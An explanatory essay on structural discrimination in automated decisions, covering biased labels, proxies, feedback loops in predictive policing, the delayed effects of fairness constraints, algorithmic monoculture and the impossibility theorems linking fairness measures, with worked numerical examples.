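# Structural discrimination in automated decisions and the case for building fairness into AI systems from the start

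## What structural discrimination is and how automated decisions are made

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or strongly influence decisions about people, whether or not a person approves them. Employers use it to sort job applications, banks to decide on loans, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The term covers more than artificial intelligence. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, applies it to simple rule-based programs as well as models that learn from data, and to software that only advises a caseworker as well as software that acts alone. Advisory software is very common.

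Structural discrimination is disadvantage that institutions, rules and past inequality together produce for a group, even where nobody intends it. Many automated decision systems learn from records of a society in which such disadvantage already exists. In the law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that the resulting discrimination is almost always an unintended product of an algorithm's use, not something a programmer chose. That makes it hard to trace or to explain to a court.

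### Kinds of discrimination

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two who has to move because a developer has bought her building to convert it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends over three hours a day on buses. Flats near the mall cost too much, and most of the suburban ones she could afford are on the other side of the city, so she puts her savings into a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She eventually finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, but the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit. Having spent her savings on the car, she can't pay it and now faces homelessness.

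If the landlord had turned Sandy away because she is a woman, that would have been intentional discrimination, the clearest case of what philosophers and European lawyers call direct discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* also counts some less obvious conduct as direct: unconscious prejudice, indifference to a group's interests, and neutral-looking rules adopted to exclude people, such as the literacy tests that southern US states once used to keep Black citizens from voting.

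The deposit rule does not mention any group. But if women in the city have much smaller savings than men, the rule shuts out far more women. Unless the landlord can adequately justify the rule, US law calls this disparate impact and European law calls it indirect discrimination, though a particular statute may not cover a particular landlord. In the leading American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina company required workers to pass a written test for promotion, and hardly any of its Black workers passed. The state had long given Black children far worse schooling, and the test did not measure skills that the jobs required. The Supreme Court ruled for the employees although nobody had shown that the company meant to exclude them.

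Sandy's situation fits neither description. The letting agent went out of his way to help her, and everybody followed the law. Yet Young denies that this is bad luck, like a lightning strike, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city that runs its housing market this way. The shortage results from the normal actions of renters, buyers, lenders, developers, planners and regulators. Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical facts (such as where an earlier generation put the railway) that determine the options open to a person in a given position. People keep a structure going by acting sensibly within it. Sandy does this too, since she shares the common preference for suburbs that helps make them too expensive for her.

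Young's example concerns housing, not race or sex, and she calls it structural injustice. On the encyclopedia's account, it becomes structural discrimination when the rules of a society's main institutions also reliably produce worse outcomes for a socially significant group, and it is unjust that they do. A disparity alone does not establish that it is unjust. Structural discrimination nearly always has deliberate discrimination somewhere in its history, even when no one now discriminates deliberately.

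Some philosophers dislike the wider use of "discrimination". In a 1990 book, Young reserved the word for intentional exclusion and called the rest oppression. Others have since argued that using one word for both a motive and a pattern of outcomes confuses people. The best reply draws on *Griggs*, where a test that would otherwise have been innocent carried the effects of past intentional discrimination in schools into employment. The wider use of the word makes that connection clear. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of Fairness and Machine Learning, explains that sociologists commonly use the wider sense.

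The choice of concept affects whom one holds responsible. Under what Young calls the liability model, one looks for the agent whose act caused the harm, and finding that agent clears the others. She thinks this is right for a landlord who discriminates or a bank that refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods. For Sandy's situation, she proposes that everyone who takes part in the process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. To the objection that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything, she answers that people can weigh their own connection to the harm, their power, their privilege and their interest in change. The law mostly follows the liability model. *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, observes that the law in most countries targets individual acts and perpetrators.

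An automated system has features of both models. It draws on records that a whole society produced, but it also has an owner, a budget and a written specification. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in the standard textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, similarly argue for studying single decisions even when the larger causes lie elsewhere, because people can bring a claim against a particular firm or agency and ask it for changes it is able to make.

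### The steps of an automated decision

A hypothetical welfare office has only enough staff to check a few of its claims each year, and it wants software to choose which ones. Someone must first decide the software's goal, which might be to catch fraud, to recover money the office paid by mistake, or to find people who receive too little. Investigators would check different households depending on the goal, so choosing one is already a judgement about whose losses matter.

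To train a model to find fraud, designers need a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. They might use past cases in which an investigator concluded that somebody had cheated. Labels often fit their goals badly. The *Introduction* to Fairness and Machine Learning cites arrests as a measure of crime and managers' reviews as a measure of a good employee. It also describes creditworthiness as a notion that lenders constructed for their own purposes, rather than a property that people simply have or lack. A flaw in the label passes into every prediction. Designers make a value judgement when they accept one kind of record as the definition of fraud, for example when they decide whether a form that arrives late counts.

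The next step is to choose the data, which are records of past cases. People pick the years, districts and categories to include, and decide that the gaps are tolerable. Boston, for example, once collected reports of potholes through an app on residents' phones. Smartphones were more common in the richer parts of the city than in poorer areas or those with many elderly people, and the data reflected that difference. Anyone who decides that such data are good enough accepts some error about the people they cover poorly.

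Designers select input variables from each case, such as rent, household size or missed appointments. They have to consider both how well a fact predicts the outcome and whether it may fairly count against a person. For example, younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges hesitate to give them longer sentences for that reason because they see young people as less blameworthy.

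Training turns all this into a rule that produces a score. In the ideal case the score is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with characteristics x who have the outcome Y. A score of 0.25 means that a quarter of the people with such a file had the outcome. It does not reveal what this particular person did or will do. To treat someone according to the record of people who resemble them on paper is a moral choice of its own, though an old and familiar one in insurance and lending; Barocas and colleagues call it a "leap of faith".

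The threshold is the score above which the office acts. Suppose that a needless investigation costs c₁, a missed case costs c₂, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a person with score p, investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁, and leaving them alone has an expected cost of p·c₂. Investigating is the cheaper course when

p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the office considers a needless investigation and a missed case equally bad, the threshold is one half. If it considers a needless investigation three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters, and if it considers a missed case three times as bad, the threshold falls to one quarter. The values of c₁ and c₂ cannot be determined from data, however much is collected. In many offices nobody writes them down, and the number of available investigators sets the threshold instead, which amounts to choosing c₁ and c₂ without discussing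 them.

A human usually takes over at this point. The caseworker may read the file afresh or simply approve what the screen shows. The office may send a friendly letter, visit the home or stop the payments. The model does not determine whether the list is used to help people or to punish them.

The last stage is the appeal. The office decides whether to tell people that software selected them, what reasons to give, who has to prove what, and whether payments continue in the meantime. In making these choices, it decides who should bear the consequences of its mistakes. Xenidis notes that many systems are so opaque that it is hard even to see that discrimination has occurred, let alone challenge it. Meanwhile, the results of the investigations go into the files used to train the next version of the model. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's decisions shape its later data.

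### Counting errors and comparing groups

Suppose the office runs its system on 100 people, 10 of whom were overpaid. The group's base rate, the share of people with the outcome, is 10 percent. A confusion matrix sorts the 100 people by the system's decision and whether they were actually overpaid.

| | Received too much | Received the right amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 24 |
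| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 18 people in the upper right cell did nothing to deserve an investigation. How large the problem looks depends on which number 18 is divided by.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged people as a share of the group | 24/100 = 24% |
| False positive rate | among people whom the system should not flag, the share it flags | 18/90 = 20% |
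| False discovery rate | among people whom the system flags, the share it should not have flagged | 18/24 = 75% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 18/100 = 18% |

An agency can therefore correctly report a false positive rate of 20 percent even though three of every four people it investigates are innocent. Even careful writers confuse these two measures. The second, the share of flagged people who are innocent, is usually called the false discovery rate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls it the false positive rate. It also helps to check what "positive" means, because a positive result is bad for the person in a fraud check but usually means getting the job in hiring.

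Fairness measures compare such figures between groups. Suppose that 20 people in a second group of 100 received too much. The system flags 48 of the 100, 12 rightly and 36 wrongly.

Statistical parity requires the system to select or flag every group at the same rate. Here the rates are 24 and 48 percent, so the condition is not met. A looser version requires only that one group's acceptance rate be at least some fraction of another's, often 80 percent. A conditional version compares only people who share a characteristic that the decision-maker considers legitimate to use, such as education, so its value as a test of fairness depends on whether using that characteristic really is legitimate.

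Equal error rates, also known as equalised odds, require every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate (the share of true cases that the system misses). The system misses 40 percent of true cases in both groups (4 of 10 and 8 of 20), but its false positive rate is 20 percent in the first group and 45 percent (36 of 80) in the second.

Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group, or P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and group a. If the system gave each flagged person a score of 0.25, it would meet the condition at that score, since flags were correct for 6 of 24 people in the first group and 12 of 48 in the second, a quarter in each. Full calibration requires the same at every other score. Predictive parity is a simpler condition that requires only that flags be correct equally often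 in each group. The system meets it too, since the false discovery rate is 75 percent in both groups. Even so, a person in the second group has twice the risk of a wrongful flag, with false positive shares of 18 percent in the first group and 36 percent in the second.

Each measure reflects a different idea of equal treatment: equal shares of a benefit or burden, equal exposure to mistakes, or scores that mean the same thing for every group. Computer scientists have proved that no realistic system can satisfy all of them at once when base rates differ between groups.

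### Why deleting race or sex does not remove its influence

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. In the United States, these include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, depending on the statute. The natural first idea is to leave these attributes out of the data, which Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a university course text, calls the folk theory of fair machine learning.

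Leaving attributes such as ethnicity or sex out of the data fails to prevent discrimination because other variables carry the same information. A variable that stands in for another is called a proxy, as a postcode can be for ethnicity. One strong proxy would be easy to spot, but many weak ones can be just as informative together. The *Classification* chapter of Fairness and Machine Learning gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals little about a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of similar clues that can reveal it in combination.

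Suppose two groups of equal size differ in their averages by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of n independent, normally distributed traits. The best possible guess of a person's group from these traits is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 54 percent with one trait, 84 percent with a hundred and 98 percent with four hundred. Real traits are correlated, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but it still rises. If group membership helps to predict the label, a model will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining data during training, even if no one intended it to.

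Removing the proxies as well is not simple, because rent, education and work history correlate with protected attributes and may also bear on the decision. Barocas (2019) writes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to say how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrying. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, goes further and questions whether race and its proxies are separate things, since each helps to make the other what it is. On that view, deleting the proxies would not leave data free of race.

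Deletion also makes discrimination harder to detect. Every comparison in the tables above requires knowing who belongs to which group, so an office that never records the attribute cannot tell whether its system treats the groups alike. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes a similar difficulty in law as a paradox, because avoiding different treatment by race or sex requires ignoring the attribute, while avoiding a disparate impact requires taking it into account.

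### What "from the start" means

Building fairness into a system "from the start" means considering it while the makers are still choosing the goal, the data and the tests. At the welfare office, these choices include whether to search for underpayments as well as overpayments, which past decisions to trust as labels, which groups to compare and on which measure, and how large a gap between groups would stop the launch. Repair after deployment means changing a system already used to judge people, for instance by moving its threshold or retraining it once complaints arrive. Some choices are easier to change later than others, since an office can move a threshold in an afternoon but may need years of new records to get a better label.

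A system still needs later checks after the early choices are made. Xenidis calls for testing before, during and after deployment, and *Fairness*, a textbook chapter for software engineers, treats fairness as a concern in every phase of development and in daily operation. The chapter adds that discussions of fairness are often unavoidably political, because the people with a stake in a system want different things from it. Who will run the later checks, and what they will be able to change, should be decided at the start.

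The first choice is whether to build a system at all. The *Classification* chapter suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be best to suspend the use of machine learning for that purpose. Sometimes a different remedy fits the problem better. Courts use software to predict which defendants will fail to appear, and may then punish them for it. Barocas and colleagues propose that it might be better to provide transport and child care so that more defendants can come. Similarly, if most of the welfare office's overpayments begin with a question on the form that applicants misread, the office can rewrite the question.

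## Models of how a neutral system reproduces inequality

A system can apply one rule to everyone, ignore race and sex, and still leave an existing inequality as large as before or larger. Researchers have built mathematical models of several ways this happens. The models are deliberately simple. Their results follow from a few assumptions about people and institutions, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

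### Labels, proxies and missing outcomes

A biased label alone can make a neutral system reproduce inequality. Suppose that 10 percent of claimants cheat in each of two groups, but the welfare office's investigators caught 60 percent of the cheats in the first group and 30 percent in the second, perhaps because they visited the first group's neighbourhoods more often. The records then show fraud rates of 6 and 3 percent, and a model that learns them perfectly will rate the first group as twice as risky. Its scores match the recorded outcomes in both groups and so pass a test of calibration, which means that someone has to compare the records with another source to find the problem. The same thing happens when a health system uses spending as the label for medical need and one group receives less care for the same illness.

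Proxies can reproduce inequality even when the labels are accurate. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of employers who used credit scores in hiring because the scores correlated with job performance. The paper draws on the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's idea of patterned inequality: where disadvantage already follows visible social lines, giving opportunities to the people most likely to succeed tends to deepen it along the same lines. An applicant rejected over a poor credit score has less money to repair it. This can happen without prejudice or faulty data, as long as past disadvantage lowers a person's present chances.

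Outcomes are often missing for people the system turned down, a problem called selective labels. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) note in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a hiring system gets feedback only on the people a firm hired. Similarly, courts learn who reoffends only among people they release. If a bank needs a repayment rate of 80 percent to break even and believes that only 70 percent of a group would repay, it lends to none of them and never discovers that 90 percent would have repaid. If it had wrongly put a group's rate above 80 percent, it would have lent, lost money and corrected its estimate. Over time the bank therefore corrects its errors in applicants' favour but not its errors against them. This assumes that the bank learns only from its own loans and makes no trial loans to people it would normally reject, since a few of these would reveal the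 errors.

Small groups are more exposed to such errors. An estimate of a rate p from n people has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate is 10 percent, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 people and 3 points with 100, so an estimate anywhere between 4 and 16 percent would not be unusual for the smaller group. These chance errors are as likely to favor a group as to harm it, but selective labels preserve the harmful ones. There is also less pressure to predict accurately for a small group, because a model that is wrong about half the members of a group making up 2 percent of the data loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. This matters when the inputs predict the outcome differently in different groups; otherwise, data on the majority improve predictions for the minority too.

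### Feedback loops

Suppose a city has two districts with equal offence rates. Police records contain 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second, perhaps because police patrolled the first more heavily years ago. In each round, patrols discover 10 more offences.

| Where the patrols go | New records per round | Records after ten rounds | First district's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | 10 and 0 | 160 and 40 | 80% |
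| In proportion to the records | 6 and 4 | 120 and 80 | 60% |

The first rule makes an old imbalance grow. The second rule never brings the share down to the 50 percent that equal offence rates would justify, even though it looks more reasonable than the first. The example assumes that police find offences only where they patrol, that patrols deter nobody and that residents report nothing.

Ensign and colleagues add chance by representing the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, an officer visits the district of that colour, and any offence the officer finds adds another ball of the same colour. If offence rates are equal, the first district's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the districts start with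 60 and 40 balls, the first district's final share averages 60 percent and is usually between 50 and 70 percent. If they start with one ball each, every final share is equally likely, even though the districts are identical.

Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. Let x be the first district's share of the records, and λ₁ and λ₂ the chances of finding an offence on a visit to each district. The first district's expected share of new records differs from x by

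x(1 − x)(λ₁ − λ₂) / (xλ₁ + (1 − x)λ₂).

The direction of the drift depends only on which district has the higher rate, so that district's share of patrols keeps growing until it has them all. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10 and 11 percent, the second district ends up with all the patrols, though this can take a very long time. On the average path, the second district's records must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the first district's records to the second's halves. Larger differences between the rates speed up the process, and so does deleting old records. In simulations using estimates of drug offences in Oakland, California, with each record having a 1 percent chance of expiring per round, the busier of two areas received all the patrols within 1,000 days, although the underlying rates would have justified sending it 56.7 percent.

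Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If a district receives 90 percent of the patrols, the police delete 90 percent of what they find there before updating the model. The records added from the two districts are then in the ratio λ₁ to λ₂, and in the simulations the allocation moved to the correct level. The repair relies on officers and residents recording offences at the true rates. The paper cites considerable evidence that crime reporting is uneven, so the repair may fail.

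This work built on a simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016; reprinted by the AI Incident Database). Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software, on Oakland's drug-crime records. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but drug use was spread fairly evenly, according to estimates based on a national health survey. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac then added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, its forecasts for those areas rose increasingly above its forecasts for the rest of the city.

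The researchers assumed the 20 percent figure, and Oakland's police did not carry out these patrols. The comparison also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, as Lum acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Still, the starting imbalance in arrests was real, and the algorithm did not correct it.

### Fairness constraints and their delayed effects

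If neutral rules can preserve a disadvantage, an obvious response is to require more equal decisions. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined what such a requirement does to people afterwards. In their main example, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

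where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change for someone who gets one.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. Borrowing then raises the person's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses more from a default, relative to what it gains from repayment, so it breaks even only at 80 percent. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 percent chance and 50 have a 40 percent chance.

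| Loans to the group, best risks first | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +12.75 |
| 80 | −5.25 |

A bank interested only in profit makes 20 loans to members of a disadvantaged group. If statistical parity requires it to match the other group's lending rate of 50 percent, the disadvantaged group does better than before. If that rate is 80 percent, 30 of the loans go to people who will probably default, and the group's average score falls. The bank could instead comply by lending less to the other group, but that is expensive when the other group is much larger. Liu and colleagues prove that parity causes harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population and the other group's lending rate is high enough.

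Requiring equal true positive rates, or lending to the same share of the people who would repay in each group, can cause harm in the same way. It can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. This happens if the bank, without the rule, would already lend to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other. Neither rule is always better. Experiments on credit scores from 2003 followed the predicted patterns.

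The result depends on the bank knowing people's true chances of repayment. If it underestimates a group's chances, it lends that group too little, and the constraint can help in more cases. Anyone who uses this model to argue against a fairness rule must therefore first show that the scores are accurate. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the group's improvement directly instead, subject to a cap on the bank's lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related method that constrains a model by its later effects. Both approaches need a reliable estimate of how decisions affect people.

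### Changing what follows a decision

In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) follow a similar lending process over many rounds, with one threshold for everyone. A borrower who pays on time gains k in repayment probability, and a borrower who pays late loses ck, so c measures how harsh the penalty is compared with the reward. Someone whose repayment probability is π can expect a change of

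k[π − c(1 − π)],

which is positive only when π is above c/(1 + c). People whom the bank refuses stay where they are.

Suppose the better-off group has at least as large a share of its people above every level of π, and nobody reaches 0 or 1 in the round. Zhang and Hosoi's main result is that no threshold will then narrow the gap between the groups' averages. People who start higher gain more from a loan and are more likely to get one.

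The result as stated is slightly too strong, because it holds only when the threshold is at least c/(1 + c). Suppose c is 1, the threshold is 0.2, everyone in the better-off group is at 0.25, and everyone in the other group is at 0.15. The bank lends only to the better-off group, whose members lose k/2 on average, so the gap shrinks. Neither group gains, which fits the paper's broader conclusion that a threshold can bring the groups closer only by harming the better-off one. In the long run, without outside help, each group splits into people who are certain to repay and people permanently stuck below the threshold.

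Zhang and Hosoi call a change to c a structural intervention because it alters the consequences of a decision rather than the decision rule. For example, lenders could let borrowers postpone mortgage payments in a crisis, or a single late payment could lower a credit score by fewer points. Their simulations compared changing the threshold alone with also reducing c, either for everyone or only for the worse-off group. A policymaker who cared mostly about equality could often change only the threshold, because doing so could make the better-off group worse off. One who cared more about total welfare more often did best by also reducing c for the worse-off group only.

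One simulation used Massachusetts mortgage applications from 2021. When the loss from late payment exceeded the gain from timely payment, and c could be reduced by a large amount, reducing it for everyone gave the best result. The simulation inferred people's risk from a few loan features and had everyone reapply in every round, so it is better read as an illustration than as a forecast for the mortgage market.

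### Measuring people's surroundings

Data on race or sex alone may not show what a structural intervention should change. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits also measure social determinants, the features of a person's surroundings that shape opportunities. The paper defines these as variables that describe a shared context, such as a neighbourhood or school, and vary largely because of social forces. The boundaries of the context must not depend on the characteristics of the people inside it. School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies and is something an intervention can improve, whereas the postcode itself does not qualify because it is only a label.

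Comparisons by protected attribute can hide large differences within a group. In Californian census data, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one American health system, white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening on average over three years later than white women in rich areas, although the same screening guideline applied to both. These figures do not identify the cause, since people in different areas also differ in other ways.

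The paper's formal result concerns a selective college that reserves places for an underrepresented minority. Applicants come from a rich or a poor region, the minority lives disproportionately in the poor one, and academic preparation depends only on the region. Let F(q) be the share of a region's applicants who reach standard q, η the minority's quota divided by its proportional share of places, and m the number of minority applicants per other applicant. The theorem states that non-minority applicants from the poor region face a tougher cut-off than minority applicants from the rich region, unless

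max F_rich(q) / F_poor(q) ≥ η / (1 + (1 − η)m).

The right-hand side is the minority's admission rate divided by everyone else's. Tang and colleagues conclude that this harm becomes more likely with a larger quota and, paradoxically, with greater equality between the regions.

The paradox is doubtful. The harm is certain if the condition fails, but it may still occur if the condition is met. If the college sets one cut-off per demographic group and the quota is at least proportional, the minority's cut-off can never be higher than the majority's, however unequal the regions are, because more of the minority's applicants come from the poor region. A quota based on group membership alone can still overlook people who face the same poor schools.

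One objection is that a social determinant is technically just another attribute for comparing groups. Tang and colleagues reply that they aim to find conditions someone could change. Their approach still needs data on protected attributes because their college model omits discrimination within a region, such as unequal treatment at the same school.

### Many institutions using one model

The models so far assume a single decision-maker. When many employers or lenders rely on the same system, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, one mistake can lead all of them to reject the same person. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this pattern systemic exclusion and argue that it can be unfair even when overall accuracy is high.

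Monoculture can also hurt the institutions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next person on the same list, including any errors in it, whereas its own recruiter would have assessed the candidates afresh. They prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally choose, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms used recruiters.

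The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Even then, the theorem shows only that some such algorithm exists. A sufficiently accurate one would leave everybody better off.

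Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is still at least half the best achievable, provided, roughly, that every source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate that condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. A ranking that systematically places better candidates from one group below worse candidates from another violates the condition, so the result is least reassuring when discrimination is the concern.

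Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. With three candidates and two vacancies, one person is left without a job under any system, and if the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person. The effect of sharing on the risk that an entire group is excluded depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded, while using a mixture may prevent this. If no algorithm ranks a whole group last, only a mixture can exclude one. A shared system may also make discrimination easier to detect.

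This reply is convincing for a fixed number of jobs but weaker for loans, because lenders can make more or fewer of them. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse one in five good borrowers. If they share a model, one in five good borrowers cannot get a loan from any of them. If their mistakes are independent, the figure is about one in ten million. Real lenders consult similar records, so the figure for them would fall in between.

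Another argument for plural systems concerns the variety of routes to success rather than the number of places. Jain and colleagues use a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a society gives all its rewards to warriors and picks them by a test at sixteen. Warriors' children, better fed and trained, usually win. Equal training would make the contest fairer, but a gifted craftsman would still have no way to earn rewards. Following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, they call such a test a severe bottleneck, because it affects many opportunities and strictly limits access to them. They want more routes to success and different ways of judging people, which ten companies' versions of the same test would not provide. Hedden and Raghavan note that one system could average many algorithms and be at least as accurate as they are separately, though they doubt that this is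 practical. Such a system would still make people's opportunities depend on a single assessment.

### From possible to common

Small changes to these models can reverse their conclusions. Zhang and Hosoi cite work by Williams and Kolter, who slightly altered Liu and colleagues' rule for how loans affect borrowers and found that unconstrained lending could widen inequality, while fairness constraints could sometimes bring groups closer to equality. A model can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it operates. To establish how many police forces, banks or employers meet those conditions, researchers need data on what these organisations record, whom they refuse and what happens to those people afterwards.

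## Measures of fairness, what can be proved about them and what they miss

An auditor comparing two groups has to choose a measure of fairness, and the usual measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same system is fair. When base rates differ between the groups, part of this conflict is mathematically unavoidable. Which measure, if any, tracks unfairness is a separate question on which philosophers disagree, and some think the main injustice lies outside anything these measures compare.

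### The arithmetic that links the measures

A system's false positive rate depends on three other numbers: the base rate p, the true positive rate TPR (the share of true cases that the system catches) and the false discovery rate FDR (the share of its flags that are wrong). In a group of N people, the system catches pN × TPR true cases. For each of these correct flags there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones, so the system wrongly flags pN × TPR × FDR/(1 − FDR) people. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people whom it should leave alone gives

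FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity, in slightly different notation, to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. The identity holds for every yes-or-no decision, whether software or a person makes it. Suppose the welfare office's system catches 60 percent of true cases in each of two groups, and 30 percent of its flags are wrong in each group.

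| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| True cases (base rate) | 350 (20%) | 700 (40%) |
| True cases caught | 210 | 420 |
| People wrongly flagged | 90 | 180 |
| People whom the system should not flag | 1,400 | 1,050 |
| False positive rate | 6.4% | 17.1% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in the second group is more than two and a half times as likely to be investigated. The second group has twice as many true cases and therefore twice as many wrong flags, which are spread across fewer innocent people.

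The office could aim for a false positive rate of 6.4 percent in the second group too. If it still caught 60 percent of true cases there, 14 percent of its flags in that group would be wrong, compared with 30 percent in the first, so a flag would be more reliable in the second group. If it instead kept the share of wrong flags at 30 percent, it would catch only 22.5 percent of the second group's true cases. The office can make any two of the three measures equal across these groups, but the third will then differ.

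This is Chouldechova's theorem: if flags are equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Strictly, the identity allows an exception. A system whose flags are never wrong has a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of true cases in each. (So can a useless system that never catches a true case.)

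Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

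The reason is short. Let s₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and s₀ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p, which rearranges to

s₀/(1 − s₁) = p/(1 − p).

If s₀ and s₁ are the same in both groups, then either the base rates are also the same or prediction is perfect, with s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. For example, if the base rates are 20 and 40 percent and true cases score 0.6 on average in both groups, innocent people score 0.10 on average in the first group and 0.27 in the second.

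When groups have equal base rates, the only method guaranteed to meet all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is no use for choosing whom to investigate. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms, and they do not recommend one condition over another.

Statistical parity adds another conflict. The share of a group that a system flags is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, these shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, so the system flags true cases no more often than anyone else. A related result in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) is that when base rates differ, removing group information from input data both overall and within each outcome class also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. The paper also extends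 the earlier results from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out meeting all the criteria at once, but a gain on one measure does not always make another worse. Suppose the welfare office finds a better source of income data and halves its wrong flags in both groups, while catching as many true cases as before. The false positive rates fall to 3.2 and 8.6 percent, so the gap between them also halves. The share of flags that are wrong falls from 30 to about 18 percent in both groups, and no measure gets worse.

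Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, make this point general. They study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group, and that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They show that a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness, miscalibration within groups and unequal average scores for people with the same outcome, equals

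(mean squared error of the score) × (the group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

They call this product the total unfairness budget. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 20 and 40 percent, the second group makes up 67 percent of true cases and 43 percent of everyone else, a difference of 0.24. Adjusting the model cannot change that difference, but reducing the squared error by a quarter reduces the total by a quarter. An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another. On standard test datasets, existing fairness methods mostly did this, and those that made predictions less accurate also tended to increase the total.

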